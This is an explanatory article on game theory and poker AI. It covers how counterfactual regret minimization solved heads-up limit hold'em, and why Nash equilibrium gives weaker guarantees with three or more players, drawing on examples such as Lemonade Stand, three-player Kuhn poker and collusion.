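# Why poker with many players is harder to solve than heads-up poker

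## How poker is modelled as a game and what it means to solve it

Poker is a family of card games in which players hold private cards and bet on who has the strongest hand. Because the cards are hidden, poker became an early model for game theory, and Émile Borel and John von Neumann both looked for a mathematical account of bluffing. Computer scientists later used poker as a test problem, and their results depend heavily on the number of players. Game theory defines perfect play for two players, known algorithms approach it, and researchers have solved one popular two-player variant for practical purposes. The theory provides much less guidance for three or more players, and nobody has solved any nine-handed form of hold'em that card rooms offer.

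Researchers give different reasons why poker with many players is harder to solve. Some say the usual definition of a solution stops being useful, some that finding a solution takes too much computation, and some that the game is too big. Others say none of this matters as long as a program plays well. All of them compare the many-player game with the two-player game, so this section describes the two-player game first.

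### The rules and the tables

Texas hold'em is the most popular variant. Two players start each hand with forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, which is normally twice as large. Every player then receives two private cards. Four betting rounds follow: one before any shared cards appear (the pre-flop), one after the dealer turns three shared cards face up (the flop), one after a fourth (the turn) and one after a fifth (the river). A player facing a bet can call by matching it, raise, or fold, which gives up the hand and every chip already put in. With no bet to match, a player can check or bet. If everyone but one player folds, that player wins the pot without showing cards. Otherwise the remaining players show their hands, and the best five-card combination of private and shared cards wins.

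In limit hold'em the rules fix the size of each bet and cap the number of raises. In no-limit hold'em a player may bet any whole number of chips up to the whole stack, subject to a minimum. The usual research format sets the big blind at 100 chips and resets both stacks to 20,000 before each hand, so every hand is an independent sample of the same game. Researchers count winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/game. A professional hopes to win about 50 mbb/game from weaker opponents.

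Heads-up poker has two players. Six-handed tables seat six, and full-ring tables seat nine or sometimes ten. People still play full-ring poker; *More Powerful Than Ever* (Pitt, 2026) describes a new feature in a commercial training tool that covers nine-player pre-flop decisions. Table size changes play even though the rules stay almost the same. A heads-up player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/game, because the big blind costs 1,000 mbb in one hand and the small blind costs 500 in the next. With six players the loss is 250, and with nine it is about 167, because each player posts the blinds less often. Waiting for good cards is therefore cheaper at a big table. Most players there fold early, but sometimes three or more see the flop, which makes it a multiway pot.

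### Information sets, strategies and ranges

Game theorists model a hand of poker as a tree. Each branching point is either a deal of cards or a player's decision, and each end point has a payoff for every player. Unlike chess players, poker players do not know exactly where in the tree they are. In Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, one betting round and at most one bet, a player holding the queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king. Those two situations form an information set, which is a group of situations that the player cannot tell apart and must therefore act the same way in. Kuhn poker has 12 information sets.

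A strategy assigns a probability to every available action at each of a player's information sets. A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each player. A player's strategy and the betting so far determine that player's range, which is the set of private hands the player may hold at that point, with a probability for each. If a player raises with aces and a few weak hands but folds everything else, a raise narrows the range to those hands.

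Poker advice of the form "with this hand, do that" falls short because it ignores the rest of the player's range. A bluff works because the same bet could also come from a strong hand, so the value of an action depends on how often the player takes it and with which other hands. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) describes the learning target as a division of action frequencies over the whole range, whereas a human player might look for the single best action given the cards they can see.

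Poker is also a constant-sum game: the players' payoffs always add up to the same number. If that number is zero, as when one player's winnings are exactly the other players' losses, the game is zero-sum. (A card room that takes a fee out of each pot breaks this, and the theory usually leaves the fee out.)

### Equilibrium and the minimax theorem

A strategy profile, which assigns a strategy to each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors played for one point a game, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose each throw a third of the time, because both average zero and neither can do better by changing. If one player instead throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, the other still averages zero but could gain by always throwing paper. That would win half the games and lose a quarter, for an average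 profit of a quarter of a point. The most that any one player could gain by changing strategy alone is the profile's deviation gain, which is a quarter of a point in this example and is zero if and only if the profile is an equilibrium.

John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium. Two-player constant-sum games have a stronger property, which von Neumann proved in 1928 as the minimax theorem. Write u(x, y) for the average payoff to player 1 when player 1 uses strategy x and player 2 uses strategy y. Then

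max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y)) = v.

The left side is the highest payoff player 1 can guarantee when player 2 knows x and responds as damagingly as possible. The middle is the lowest payoff player 2 can hold player 1 to when player 1 knows y. By the theorem, both equal v, the value of the game, so a player with an optimal strategy loses nothing by revealing it in advance.

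An equilibrium strategy therefore guarantees Player 1 at least the value v on average against any opponent, even one who has read the strategy in full. In heads-up poker the players swap the dealer's position every hand, so neither keeps the advantage of the better seat. Over time, an equilibrium player at least breaks even on average.

The theorem also means that equilibrium strategies computed separately still form an equilibrium when combined. Suppose one team finds the equilibrium (x, y) and another finds (x′, y′), and player 1 uses x while player 2 uses y′. Player 1 gets at least v by playing x, whatever player 2 does, and can get at most v against y′, so player 1's payoff is exactly v. Neither player can do better by switching strategies, so (x, y′) is an equilibrium too. A player can therefore compute a strategy without knowing which equilibrium the opponent has picked. Brown and Sandholm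 (2019) single out two-player zero-sum games as a special case in this respect.

Neither property guarantees that an equilibrium strategy wins as much as possible. In rock-paper-scissors, it only breaks even on average, even against someone who always throws rock. In poker, however, an opponent who makes plain errors, such as calling with hopeless hands, loses chips to an equilibrium player who isn't trying to exploit them.

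### What counts as a solution

With two players, solving poker means finding a strategy that secures the game's value against every opponent. The computer scientist Victor Allis distinguished three levels of solution. An ultra-weak solution determines the game's value, a weak solution provides strategies that achieve that value from the start of the game, and a strong solution does the same for every legal position. A strong solution has no clear meaning in poker, because the value of a position in the middle of a hand depends on the players' ranges at that point.

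Solving large poker games exactly is infeasible, so researchers also need a way to judge how close a strategy is to a solution. For a single strategy in a two-player game, the measure is exploitability, which is how far the strategy's expected result falls below the value of the game against its worst-case opponent. (Papers on multiplayer games often use the same word for deviation gain.) *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved*, by Bowling, Burch and colleagues, sets a threshold by imagining an opponent who knows the strategy's worst weakness and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. Results in heads-up limit hold'em have a standard deviation of about five big blinds a hand, so over that many hands an edge below roughly 1 mbb/game could not be distinguished from luck with 95% confidence. The paper calls a game "essentially weakly solved" once a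 strategy's exploitability is below that threshold.

### How counterfactual regret minimization works

Most strong poker programs are based on counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), an algorithm that learns by self-play. It starts by playing randomly and shifts towards the actions that would have done better so far.

Regret is the difference between what an action would have earned and what the current strategy earned. Tracking regret for every whole strategy is impractical because there are too many of them. Leduc poker, a test game with six cards and two betting rounds, has only 288 information sets but more than 10^86 strategies that involve no randomness. CFR instead keeps one running total for each action at each information set, and these totals give an upper bound on the regret of the whole strategy.

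In each iteration, the algorithm holds the current strategies fixed and calculates the average payoff of each action at each information set, weighted by the probability that the cards and the opponent's play lead there. The weight leaves out the probability that the player's own actions lead there, which is why the payoff is called "counterfactual". From each action's payoff, the algorithm subtracts the payoff of the player's current mix of actions, then adds the difference to that action's running total. It then sets the next strategy by regret matching, which gives each action with a positive total a probability proportional to that total and gives the other actions zero probability. If no total is positive, all actions become equally likely.

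In a simple river example, the pot holds 16 chips and one player, the bettor, may bet 8. The bettor has the winning hand half the time and always bets it. Otherwise, the bettor has a losing hand and must choose between bluffing and giving up. When the bettor bets, the other player, the caller, sees the bet but not the bettor's hand, and must call or fold.

At the start, the bettor bluffs half the time when holding nothing, and the caller calls half the time. A bluff wins 16 if the caller folds and loses 8 if the caller calls, an average of 4, while giving up earns 0. The bettor holds nothing in half of all deals, so averaged over every deal, bluffing is worth 2 and the current half-and-half mix is worth 1. Subtracting the mix's value gives bluffing a regret of +1 and giving up a regret of −1. For the caller, a call wins 24 against a bluff, which happens in a quarter of deals, and loses 8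 against a real hand, which happens in half. Calling is therefore worth 6 − 4 = 2, folding 0 and the current mix 1, so calling gets a regret of +1 and folding −1.

| Iteration | Bluffs with nothing | Calls a bet | Totals afterwards: bluff, give up | Totals afterwards: call, fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | +1, +3 | +1, −9 |
| 3 | 25% | 100% | −2, +4 | +1, −8 |
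| 4 | 0% | 100% | −6, +4 | +1, −4 |

In the second iteration the bettor always bluffs and always gets called, so the regret for giving up rises by 4. The regret totals are now 1 for bluffing and 3 for giving up, so in the third iteration the bettor bluffs with probability 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Soon the bettor stops bluffing altogether. The caller keeps calling bets made with strong hands for a while, then learns to fold, which makes bluffing profitable again.

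These strategies keep swinging, but their averages settle down. After nine iterations, the average bluffing rate is about 19% and the average calling rate about 63%. The equilibrium is a bluffing rate of one third and a calling rate of two thirds, where neither player gains by bluffing or calling more or less often. In a longer game, when averaging, the algorithm weights each iteration's strategy at an information set by how likely the player was to reach that set using that strategy.

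Fu, Liu and colleagues state in *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* that after T iterations each player's average regret is at most a constant divided by the square root of T. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' average regrets are at most ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by abandoning their average strategy. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes four times as many iterations. The proof that the average strategies approach an equilibrium does not apply with three or more players.

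### Limit hold'em: essentially solved in 2015

Heads-up limit hold'em is the smallest poker game that people play competitively. It has 3.19 × 10^14 information sets, or 1.38 × 10^13 once equivalent suits are merged. In 2012 the largest simplified version anyone had solved with CFR was hundreds of times smaller. Storing the regrets and the strategy would have taken 262 terabytes, so Bowling and colleagues compressed and spread them over the disks of 200 computers.

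They also changed the algorithm so that a running total never falls below zero, a variant known as CFR+. In the river example, folding had a total of −9 after two iterations, so the caller didn't try it again for several more. Under CFR+, the caller would have tried folding again as soon as it proved useful. The computation ran for 1,579 iterations over 68.5 days, about 900 years of work for a single processor core. The resulting program, Cepheus, has a measured exploitability of 0.986 mbb/game, just under the threshold.

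That figure is calculated over the whole game, so it applies to every possible opponent. By the same calculation, the dealer's seat is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/game. Players have long argued about whether the dealer should ever just call as the opening move. Cepheus does so only 0.06% of the time, which supports those who advise against it.

### No-limit hold'em: abstraction and subgame solving

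Free choice of bet size makes the no-limit game vastly larger. Heads-up no-limit hold'em, with the stack sizes usually used in research, has about 10^161 decision points, too many for any computer to go through even once. Programs therefore use an abstraction, a smaller game that allows only some bet sizes and treats similar hands as the same. They solve this smaller game with CFR and use the solution to play the full game.

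An opponent can make bets that the small game leaves out. If the small game contains bets of 100 and 200, and an opponent bets 150, the program has to round to one of them. This can lead to heavy losses. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports tests using local best response, a method that looks for profitable replies without planning any later bets. It could beat each of the leading abstraction-based programs it was tried on by more than 3,000 mbb/game, which is more than four times the 750 mbb/game a player loses by folding every hand.

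Subgame solving corrects much of this by computing a finer strategy for the rest of the hand once play has reached a given point, using the actual bets and cards. Unlike a chess position, a poker position can't be analysed without considering how it arose. The right calling rate on the river depends on how often the opponent gets there with a weak hand, which depends on earlier play, including play in branches of the tree that this hand never entered. If the program simply assumes a range for the opponent, an opponent who arrives with a different range can exploit it.

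Safe subgame solving avoids this problem by fixing payoffs, whereas the naive method fixes a range. For each hand the opponent might hold, the program estimates what that hand was worth under the old strategy for the whole game. It then searches for a new strategy that, as far as possible, keeps every hand from earning more than its estimate. Brown and Sandholm (2017) prove that in two-player zero-sum games, if these estimates are off by at most Δ, exploitability ends up at most 2Δ above the lowest level achievable by changing only the subgames. In their tests on reduced poker games, safe solving always cut exploitability more than fourfold. Naive solving cut it even further in one game, but in another left it nearly ten times as high as with no subgame solving.

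Two programs brought these methods to the full heads-up no-limit game at almost the same time. One of them, DeepStack, computes its strategy afresh at every decision instead of storing one for the whole game. It looks only a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate what each hand is worth beyond that point, given both players' ranges. Its designers proved that the method can come arbitrarily close to equilibrium with accurate estimates and enough iterations, but they acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover the version that played, which considered only a few bet sizes. Thirty-three professionals played 44,852 hands against it in late 2016, and it won 492 mbb/game. They were not the strongest players available, and *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) calls them "non-elite". Only 11 finished the 3,000 hands they were asked to play.

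Libratus, by Brown and Sandholm, played stronger opponents. It plays the first two betting rounds mostly from a detailed precomputed strategy called the blueprint. From the third round on it solves subgames, and it solves a new one whenever the opponent makes a bet that isn't in its abstraction. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four leading heads-up specialists. Overnight, it computed responses to the early bet sizes that its opponents had used most and that its blueprint handled worst. It won by 147 mbb/game and beat each specialist individually.

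Libratus's strength seems to have come from subgame solving. Against the previous best program, the raw blueprint lost by 8 ± 15 mbb/game, which is no better than even, while Libratus with subgame solving won by 63 ± 28 mbb/game.

### Beating the best players is not solving the game

Neither program has an exploitability figure like the one for Cepheus, because the no-limit game is too large for anyone to compute a strategy's worst-case opponent. The programs' designers can instead report wins and the results of partial attacks, such as local best response.

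A poker program's match results can be a poor guide to its exploitability, as shown in limit hold'em, where both have been measured. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved*, an extended version of the original paper, matched Cepheus, whose play is near-perfect, against older programs. The 2009 edition of Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's competition entry, lost to Cepheus by only 18.9 mbb/game, but its exploitability was 440.8. The 2008 edition lost by slightly more, 22.5, but its exploitability was much lower, at 266.8. Ranking the two by their results against Cepheus would therefore put the more exploitable program first.

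In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always throws rock breaks even against an equilibrium player but loses every game to someone who notices. An equilibrium player gains when an opponent chooses actions that are bad in themselves, but not when the opponent only gets the frequencies wrong. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction about its own test, which pits programs against GTO Wizard AI in heads-up no-limit matches. GTO Wizard AI is a general agent for two-player and multiplayer poker that computes its strategies during play and aims to approximate an equilibrium. It beat Slumbot, the 2018 winner of the annual computer competition, by 194 mbb/game over 150,000 hands. The paper describes GTO Wizard AI's exploitability as close to zero, but the benchmark measures win rate.

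Research from 2026 still treats heads-up no-limit hold'em as unsolved, and Fu and colleagues call solving games of this kind "a pivotal challenge". *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) trains a new heads-up agent and tests it in matches against Slumbot and against an attack called local best response. The attack lost heavily to the finished agent, but it gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so the result doesn't show how much a better attack would win. The same was true when local best response failed against DeepStack nine years earlier. When limit hold'em was solved in 2015, Michael Bowling told Inside Science that the no-limit game would probably never be solved. Programs have since become far better at playing it, but nobody has published a strategy for it with a proven exploitability bound anywhere near 1 mbb/game.

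## The view that equilibrium is the wrong target with three or more players

In heads-up poker, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game, on average, against any opponent, and strategies from different equilibria can be combined and still form an equilibrium. Both guarantees fail once a third player joins, so even if someone computed an exact Nash equilibrium for nine-handed hold'em, it would not protect the player using it. Some researchers therefore think that multiplayer poker lacks a goal worth computing, which better algorithms and faster computers would not fix.

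Poker players often overlook this. Steve Zolotow, a professional gambler, writes in Card Player's *Myths and Misconceptions About Game Theory And Poker Solvers* that solver solutions "will make you unexploitable", without limiting the claim to two players. He does warn that an equilibrium need not be a good outcome. In his example, a group of regulars plays every day at a casino that takes 5% of each pot, although the casino next door takes only 4%. Anyone who moved alone would find no game there, so staying is an equilibrium.

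### Why the two-player guarantees fail

In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent can hurt an equilibrium player only by gaining, and at an equilibrium the opponent can't gain by changing strategy. With three players, an opponent can change strategy without gaining anything and still cost the player money, which goes to the other opponent. Two opponents can also change strategy at the same time, and equilibrium only rules out gains by a player who changes strategy alone.

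*Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a three-player voting game that von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in the 1940s. Each player picks 0 or 1. If all three agree, nobody wins or loses anything. Otherwise the two in the majority get half a point each and the third player loses a point. Everyone picking 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone picking 1. A player who follows the first equilibrium while the other two follow the second loses a point every round, even though all three are using exact equilibrium strategies.

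The game has no single value for a player to secure, either. A player who has to reveal a strategy in advance can do no better than flip a coin, which loses half a point on average if the other two pick the same number. A player who instead knows the opponents' probabilities, and that they choose independently, can always average at least zero. With two players, the minimax theorem makes these two figures equal, but here they are −1/2 and 0.

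### Lemonade Stand: equilibria that do not fit together

*The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes a programming contest based on the Lemonade Stand game. Three sellers simultaneously choose among twelve spots arranged around an island like the numbers on a clock. Each seller earns a dollar for every spot between their stand and the next one clockwise, plus the same counterclockwise, counting adjacent stands as one spot apart. If two sellers share a spot, they get $6 each and the third gets $12. If all three do, they get $8 each. The total is always $24.

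| Alice | Bob | Candy | Alice earns | Bob earns | Candy earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 o'clock | 4 o'clock | 8 o'clock | $8 | $8 | $8 |
| 12 o'clock | 6 o'clock | 3 o'clock | $9 | $9 | $6 |
| 12 o'clock | 1 o'clock | 11 o'clock | $2 | $11 | $11 |

The first row is an equilibrium because a seller who moves alone earns at most $8. Shifting all three stands around by one spot gives another equilibrium, with stands at 1, 5 and 9, and two more shifts give two more. Suppose each seller correctly works out one of these four equilibria and picks a spot from it. Alice picks 12, Bob picks 1 and Candy picks 11. Alice then earns $2, the lowest payoff in the game, as the last row of the table shows. Brown and Sandholm use a version on a continuous ring, which has infinitely many equilibria with equally spaced stands, to argue that playing an equilibrium strategy might be unwise even if someone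 could compute it.

The middle row is also an equilibrium. Alice and Bob stand opposite each other, and Candy gets $6 wherever she goes. A seller can guarantee an average of $6 by picking a spot at random. That is the most any seller can guarantee, and it is $2 less than an equal share. In a symmetric two-player game, a player can always guarantee an equal share.

The contest rewarded finding a partner. Nine teams entered each year, and each game lasted 100 rounds. Random play would put two stands opposite each other in about 23% of rounds, but this happened in 67.6% of rounds in the first contest and 96.7% in the second. In an earlier trial run, a program that never moved had beaten several sophisticated ones, presumably because the others could settle opposite it.

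### Offense-Defense: an equilibrium player who loses

Alice's trouble came from a mismatch between equilibria, but an equilibrium player can also lose when everyone starts from the same equilibrium. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) demonstrates this with a small game called Offense-Defense. Player 0 either relaxes or defends, and players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or one another. An attacker takes an amount β from player 0 if player 0 relaxes, and nothing if player 0 defends. If player 1 or 2 attacks the other, the attacker takes β only if the other is attacking player 0.

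| Player 1 attacks | Player 2 attacks | Payoffs to 0, 1, 2 if player 0 relaxes | Payoffs to 0, 1, 2 if player 0 defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 | Player 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Player 0 | Player 1 | −β, 0, +β | 0, −β, +β |
| Player 2 | Player 0 | −β, +β, 0 | 0, +β, −β |
| Player 0 | Player 0 | −2β, +β, +β | 0, 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium, player 0 relaxes, players 1 and 2 attack each other, and everyone gets 0. If only player 1 switches to attacking player 0, player 1 takes β from player 0 but loses β to player 2, and so gains nothing. If both switch to attacking player 0, each gains β and player 0 loses 2β. MacQueen and Wright call this shortfall player 0's vulnerability, which is how much worse a strategy can do against new opponents than it did against the original ones.

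A supporter of equilibrium could answer that player 0 should defend, because player 0 loses nothing by doing so and defending is also part of an equilibrium. That answer works in this game, but in Lemonade Stand no choice of equilibrium helps, because no strategy guarantees more than $6.

### A family of equilibria in three-player Kuhn poker

A similar problem arises in poker. In three-player Kuhn poker, each player puts in one chip and gets one card from a four-card deck, and there is one betting round with a single bet of one chip. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, ran a version of CFR many times with different random seeds, found a pattern in the results, and proved that it describes an infinite family of equilibria.

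A full strategy profile for this game consists of 48 probabilities. Szafron and colleagues show that 21 of them have only one sensible value: a player should never call with the lowest card, for instance, and should always call with the highest. Much of the remaining freedom belongs to player 2. Player 1 always checks first, and player 2 can then bet with one of the two weakest cards up to a quarter of the time. Write b for the larger of player 2's betting rates with those two cards. In equilibrium, the average payoffs in chips per hand are

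player 1: −(1/2 + b)/24, player 2: −1/48, player 3: (1 + b)/24.

Player 2's payoff does not depend on b, but player 2 moves money from player 1 to player 3 by betting more often with weak cards. The table gives the extremes in units of 1/96 of a chip, along with a third case in which players 2 and 3 use strategies from different equilibria.

| Situation | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
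| Player 2 never bets with the two weakest cards | −2 | −2 | +4 |
| Player 2 bets with each of them a quarter of the time | −3 | −2 | +5 |
| Players 2 and 3 use different equilibria | −2 | −3 | +5 |

Player 1's loss is 50% larger in the second row than in the first. The family contains only one strategy for player 1, and no other strategy would reduce the loss. In the third row, player 2 does worse by following one equilibrium while player 3 follows another. This combination is not an equilibrium, since player 2 could win back the lost 1/96 of a chip by switching strategies.

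Some strategies in the family are safer than others. If player 2 bets equally often with the two weakest cards, player 2 never does worse than −2. If player 3 never bets the lowest card after two checks, player 3 never does worse than +4. Both guarantees assume that the other players also choose strategies from the family. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) describes a program that plays these safer strategies, although it acknowledges that Nash equilibrium has no theoretical benefits in a three-player game.

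The sums are small, about a hundredth of the opening chip per hand, and the proof doesn't show how large the effect would be in hold'em. But nobody designed Kuhn poker to have this property, and at least one other small poker game has it too. *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (Billingham, 2017) finds every equilibrium of an even smaller game, where one player can again shift profit between the other two without losing anything, once the pot is large enough. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) points out that two-player zero-sum games cannot have equilibria with different payoffs.

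### Morton's theorem: when an opponent's mistake costs the leader

In heads-up poker, an equilibrium player can count on profiting from an opponent's plain errors. The poker author David Sklansky based his "Fundamental Theorem of Poker" on the idea that players gain when their opponents make mistakes. Morton (1997) argued in a newsgroup post, *Going Too Far & Implicit Collusion*, that this idea often fails in multiway pots.

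In Morton's example, one card is still to come. The leader has a pair of kings. A second player needs one of the nine unseen hearts to make a flush. A third has a pair of nines, and only four cards would make that the best hand. The three hands and the four shared cards account for ten cards, which leaves 42. (Morton divided by 46 by mistake, so the figures in the post differ slightly from these.) The pot holds six bets. The leader bets one more, the second player calls, and the third must decide.

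A call risks one bet to win the eight already in the pot, and it succeeds 4 times in 42. Its average gain of 32/42 of a bet is smaller than its average loss of 38/42, so folding is right. The table compares folding with calling, in units of 1/42 of a bet. It shows the average share of the final pot for the leader and the flush draw, and the average profit from the decision for the player with nines.

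| | Leader | Flush draw | Pair of nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nines fold | 264 | 72 | 0 |
| Nines call | 261 | 81 | −6 |
| Effect of the call | −3 | +9 | −6 |

The bad call costs the caller 6 units and the leader 3, and the player with the flush draw gains all 9. The leader would therefore have preferred the caller to play correctly. When the player with the nines calls, the pot grows by one bet, but the leader now loses on four cards that would otherwise have won it.

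Jazbo Burns, replying in the same thread, worked out a general rule and named it Morton's theorem. Suppose the leader wins with a of the remaining cards, the first caller with b and the next player with c, and the pot holds p bets when the next player decides. If there is no more betting, the next player should call only if p is greater than (a + b)/c. The leader wants a fold when p is greater than a/c. If b and c are above zero, a call at any pot size between these two values is a mistake that also hurts the leader. In Morton's example, the values are 7.25 and 9.5 bets, including the two just made.

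It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Erik Reuter, another participant, pointed out that the leader would be happy to get a call from someone drawing to a smaller flush, who has no chance of winning. A raise meant to push out the nines might push out that player too. Mike Caro, the poker writer whose advice Morton had criticised, later wrote in Poker1's *Understanding the nature of poker* that he did not disagree with the theory but did not think it contradicted him or Sklansky. The example also covers a single hand in which all the cards are known. Over many hands, a strong player may still profit from someone who calls too much, but the profit is no longer automatic because a third player can collect it.

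### Collusion, agreed and unintended

In Morton's example, the players with the flush draw and the nines together gain 3 units from the bad call, exactly what the leader loses. If they split their winnings after the game, they would be colluding. Morton calls the effect implicit collusion because neither player needs to know it is happening.

Players can also collude deliberately, which isn't a threat in heads-up poker. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) distinguishes collusion from cheating. Colluding partners use only legal actions but choose them for their joint benefit, whereas telling each other their cards would be cheating, because the rules don't give them that information. One partner might reraise every time the other raises, whatever the cards, to drive everyone else out of the pot.

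Mazrooei and colleagues measured how much two players can gain by favoring each other in a three-player limit hold'em game with only two betting rounds. They used CFR to train pairs of partners, each of whom valued the other's winnings at 90% of their own. Without revealing their cards to each other, the partners had an average advantage of 53 mbb/game over an opponent that CFR had trained for the ordinary game. That is about what a professional aims for against weaker players. CFR does not guarantee an equilibrium with three players, so the opponent's strategy may have had other flaws, but even an exact equilibrium would have offered no guarantee against the partners.

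A player can guard against collusion, but it wins less if it does so when no one is colluding. The researchers also trained defensive strategies to lose as little as possible to a pair of partners, then played 14 programs against one another in every combination of three. A strong program that always defended won 20 mbb/game on average, compared with 32 for one that always played normally. Another program that defended only against actual partners also won about 32. Most tables had no partners, so always defending reduced winnings by more than a third.

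The field also included accidental colluders, programs that always played as if the neighbour on one side were a partner. They represented weak players who only seem to be colluding. They did badly, with the two strong versions averaging +3 and −11 mbb/game. Accidental collusion usually hurts the player who does it, but a third player can lose money as well.

In its announcement of Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's six-handed poker program, Facebook (2019) accepts that a player can lose with an exact equilibrium strategy, but adds that poker gives players little opportunity to communicate and collude. A reader commenting on *Let's Read*, an online summary of the Pluribus paper, thought that playing close to equilibrium against people who rarely collude "will make you rich". Both may be right about typical poker games, but their claims depend on how opponents tend to behave, whereas the heads-up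 guarantee holds whatever the opponent does.

### Proposed replacements

Game theorists have proposed other solution concepts. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint plan from a distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each player their part, and no player gains by disobeying after hearing it. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no player gains by committing to a fixed strategy before hearing their part. Every Nash equilibrium meets both conditions. These concepts are attractive because efficient algorithms can find both kinds of equilibrium with any number of players, and self-play with a regret-minimising algorithm leads to the coarse kind.

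But a poker table has no mediator, so each player has to play their own part of the distribution, known as a marginal strategy, without the correlation. Suppose a traffic light at a crossing lets one of two drivers go, each half the time. Without the light, each driver's marginal strategy is to go half the time at random, so both drive into the crossing a quarter of the time. If a crash is much worse than a wait, either driver would do better to stop. MacQueen and Wright note that players who all take their marginal strategies from the same correlated equilibrium may not be in equilibrium. Players also still have to choose between equilibria. In the voting game, "everyone picks 0" and "everyone picks 1" are both correlated equilibria, so Ge and colleagues conclude that a player can still lose by following the wrong one.

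Team-maxmin equilibrium deals with collusion directly. A team whose members share a payoff faces a single opponent and chooses the strategies that guarantee it the highest payoff against that opponent's best reply. According to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023), this equilibrium has a unique value, and no other equilibrium is better for the team. The team therefore knows which equilibrium to choose.

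*Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2020) studies a stronger version in which the team members agree on a joint random plan before play starts. In the voting game, two partners who choose independently can guarantee a combined total of only 0, because the third player can always find a reply that avoids a loss. If the partners instead secretly flip one coin and both play the result, the third player is the odd one out half the time, and the partners win half a point between them on average.

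With a joint plan, the team acts as one player and the minimax theorem applies again, so the lone opponent also has a strategy with a guaranteed minimum expected payoff. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn such games, including poker with colluding players, into an equivalent two-player game that CFR can solve, though the new game can be exponentially larger.

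This goal is too pessimistic for ordinary poker. A player at a nine-handed table would have to prepare for eight opponents who pool their winnings, and few people would sit down at such a table. In Lemonade Stand, the same caution guarantees $6, when an equal share is $8. The program that always played defensively in the collusion experiment did worse because of a milder form of this caution.

Ge and colleagues propose a different goal, which is to win at least an equal share of the total. They prove that a player can do this by learning from how the opponents play, provided the opponents all use the same strategy and change it slowly. Such a strategy depends on who else is playing, so nobody could work it out from the rules alone. They argue that large gaming platforms come close to meeting the two conditions on opponents, since opponents come from a big pool. If either condition fails,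 there are games in which no strategy can secure an equal share.

Brown and Sandholm judged that no solution concept had convincingly overcome the shortcomings of Nash equilibrium. With Pluribus, they aimed to consistently beat strong human players.

### The case for keeping Nash equilibrium

Other researchers keep Nash equilibrium as the target. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) calls it a central solution concept and measures progress by deviation gain. When players choose independently, at least one player in any profile that is not a Nash equilibrium could do better by changing only their own strategy, and so would have a reason to ignore advice to play that profile. This argument holds even if an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee a player any particular result.

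On this view, the examples above show that players must choose carefully among equilibria. In Offense-Defense, player 0 should pick the equilibrium with defence. In three-player Kuhn poker, players 2 and 3 can pick the safer equilibria in the family. In Lemonade Stand, the contestants mostly coordinated without talking.

The argument works better as advice to a whole table than to one player. Deviation gain describes a complete profile, which contains a strategy for every player. If a profile of nine strategies has a deviation gain of zero, each strategy does as well as possible against the other eight, but a player who uses one of them cannot be sure that the opponents will use the rest.

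There is also less reason to expect players to reach an equilibrium when there are more than two of them. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) describes a 1995 result by the game theorists Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger about what players must know for their expectations of each other to form an equilibrium. With two players, it is enough for each to know the payoffs, that the other is rational and what the other expects. With more players, the result assumes that everyone started from the same prior beliefs and that their expectations are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. One reason for these stronger assumptions is that a player facing two opponents may suspect that their actions are linked, and no pair of independent strategies matches that belief. Strangers at a poker table are unlikely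 to know this much about each other.

In *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2026) computed equilibria of the full three-player Kuhn game in under 17 seconds each and checked them numerically. A player who used one of them would still not know which of the game's infinitely many equilibria the other two players had chosen.

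## The view that the obstacle is the cost of computing an equilibrium

Some researchers accept Nash equilibrium as the goal for multiplayer poker and think the difficulty is computing one. Ganzfried (2025), in *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, calls this task perhaps the "last frontier" among the standard kinds of game. Nash's theorem guarantees that nine-handed hold'em has an equilibrium, as long as stacks are finite, but on this view players lack a method for finding one in a reasonable time.

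### Two players: a linear program

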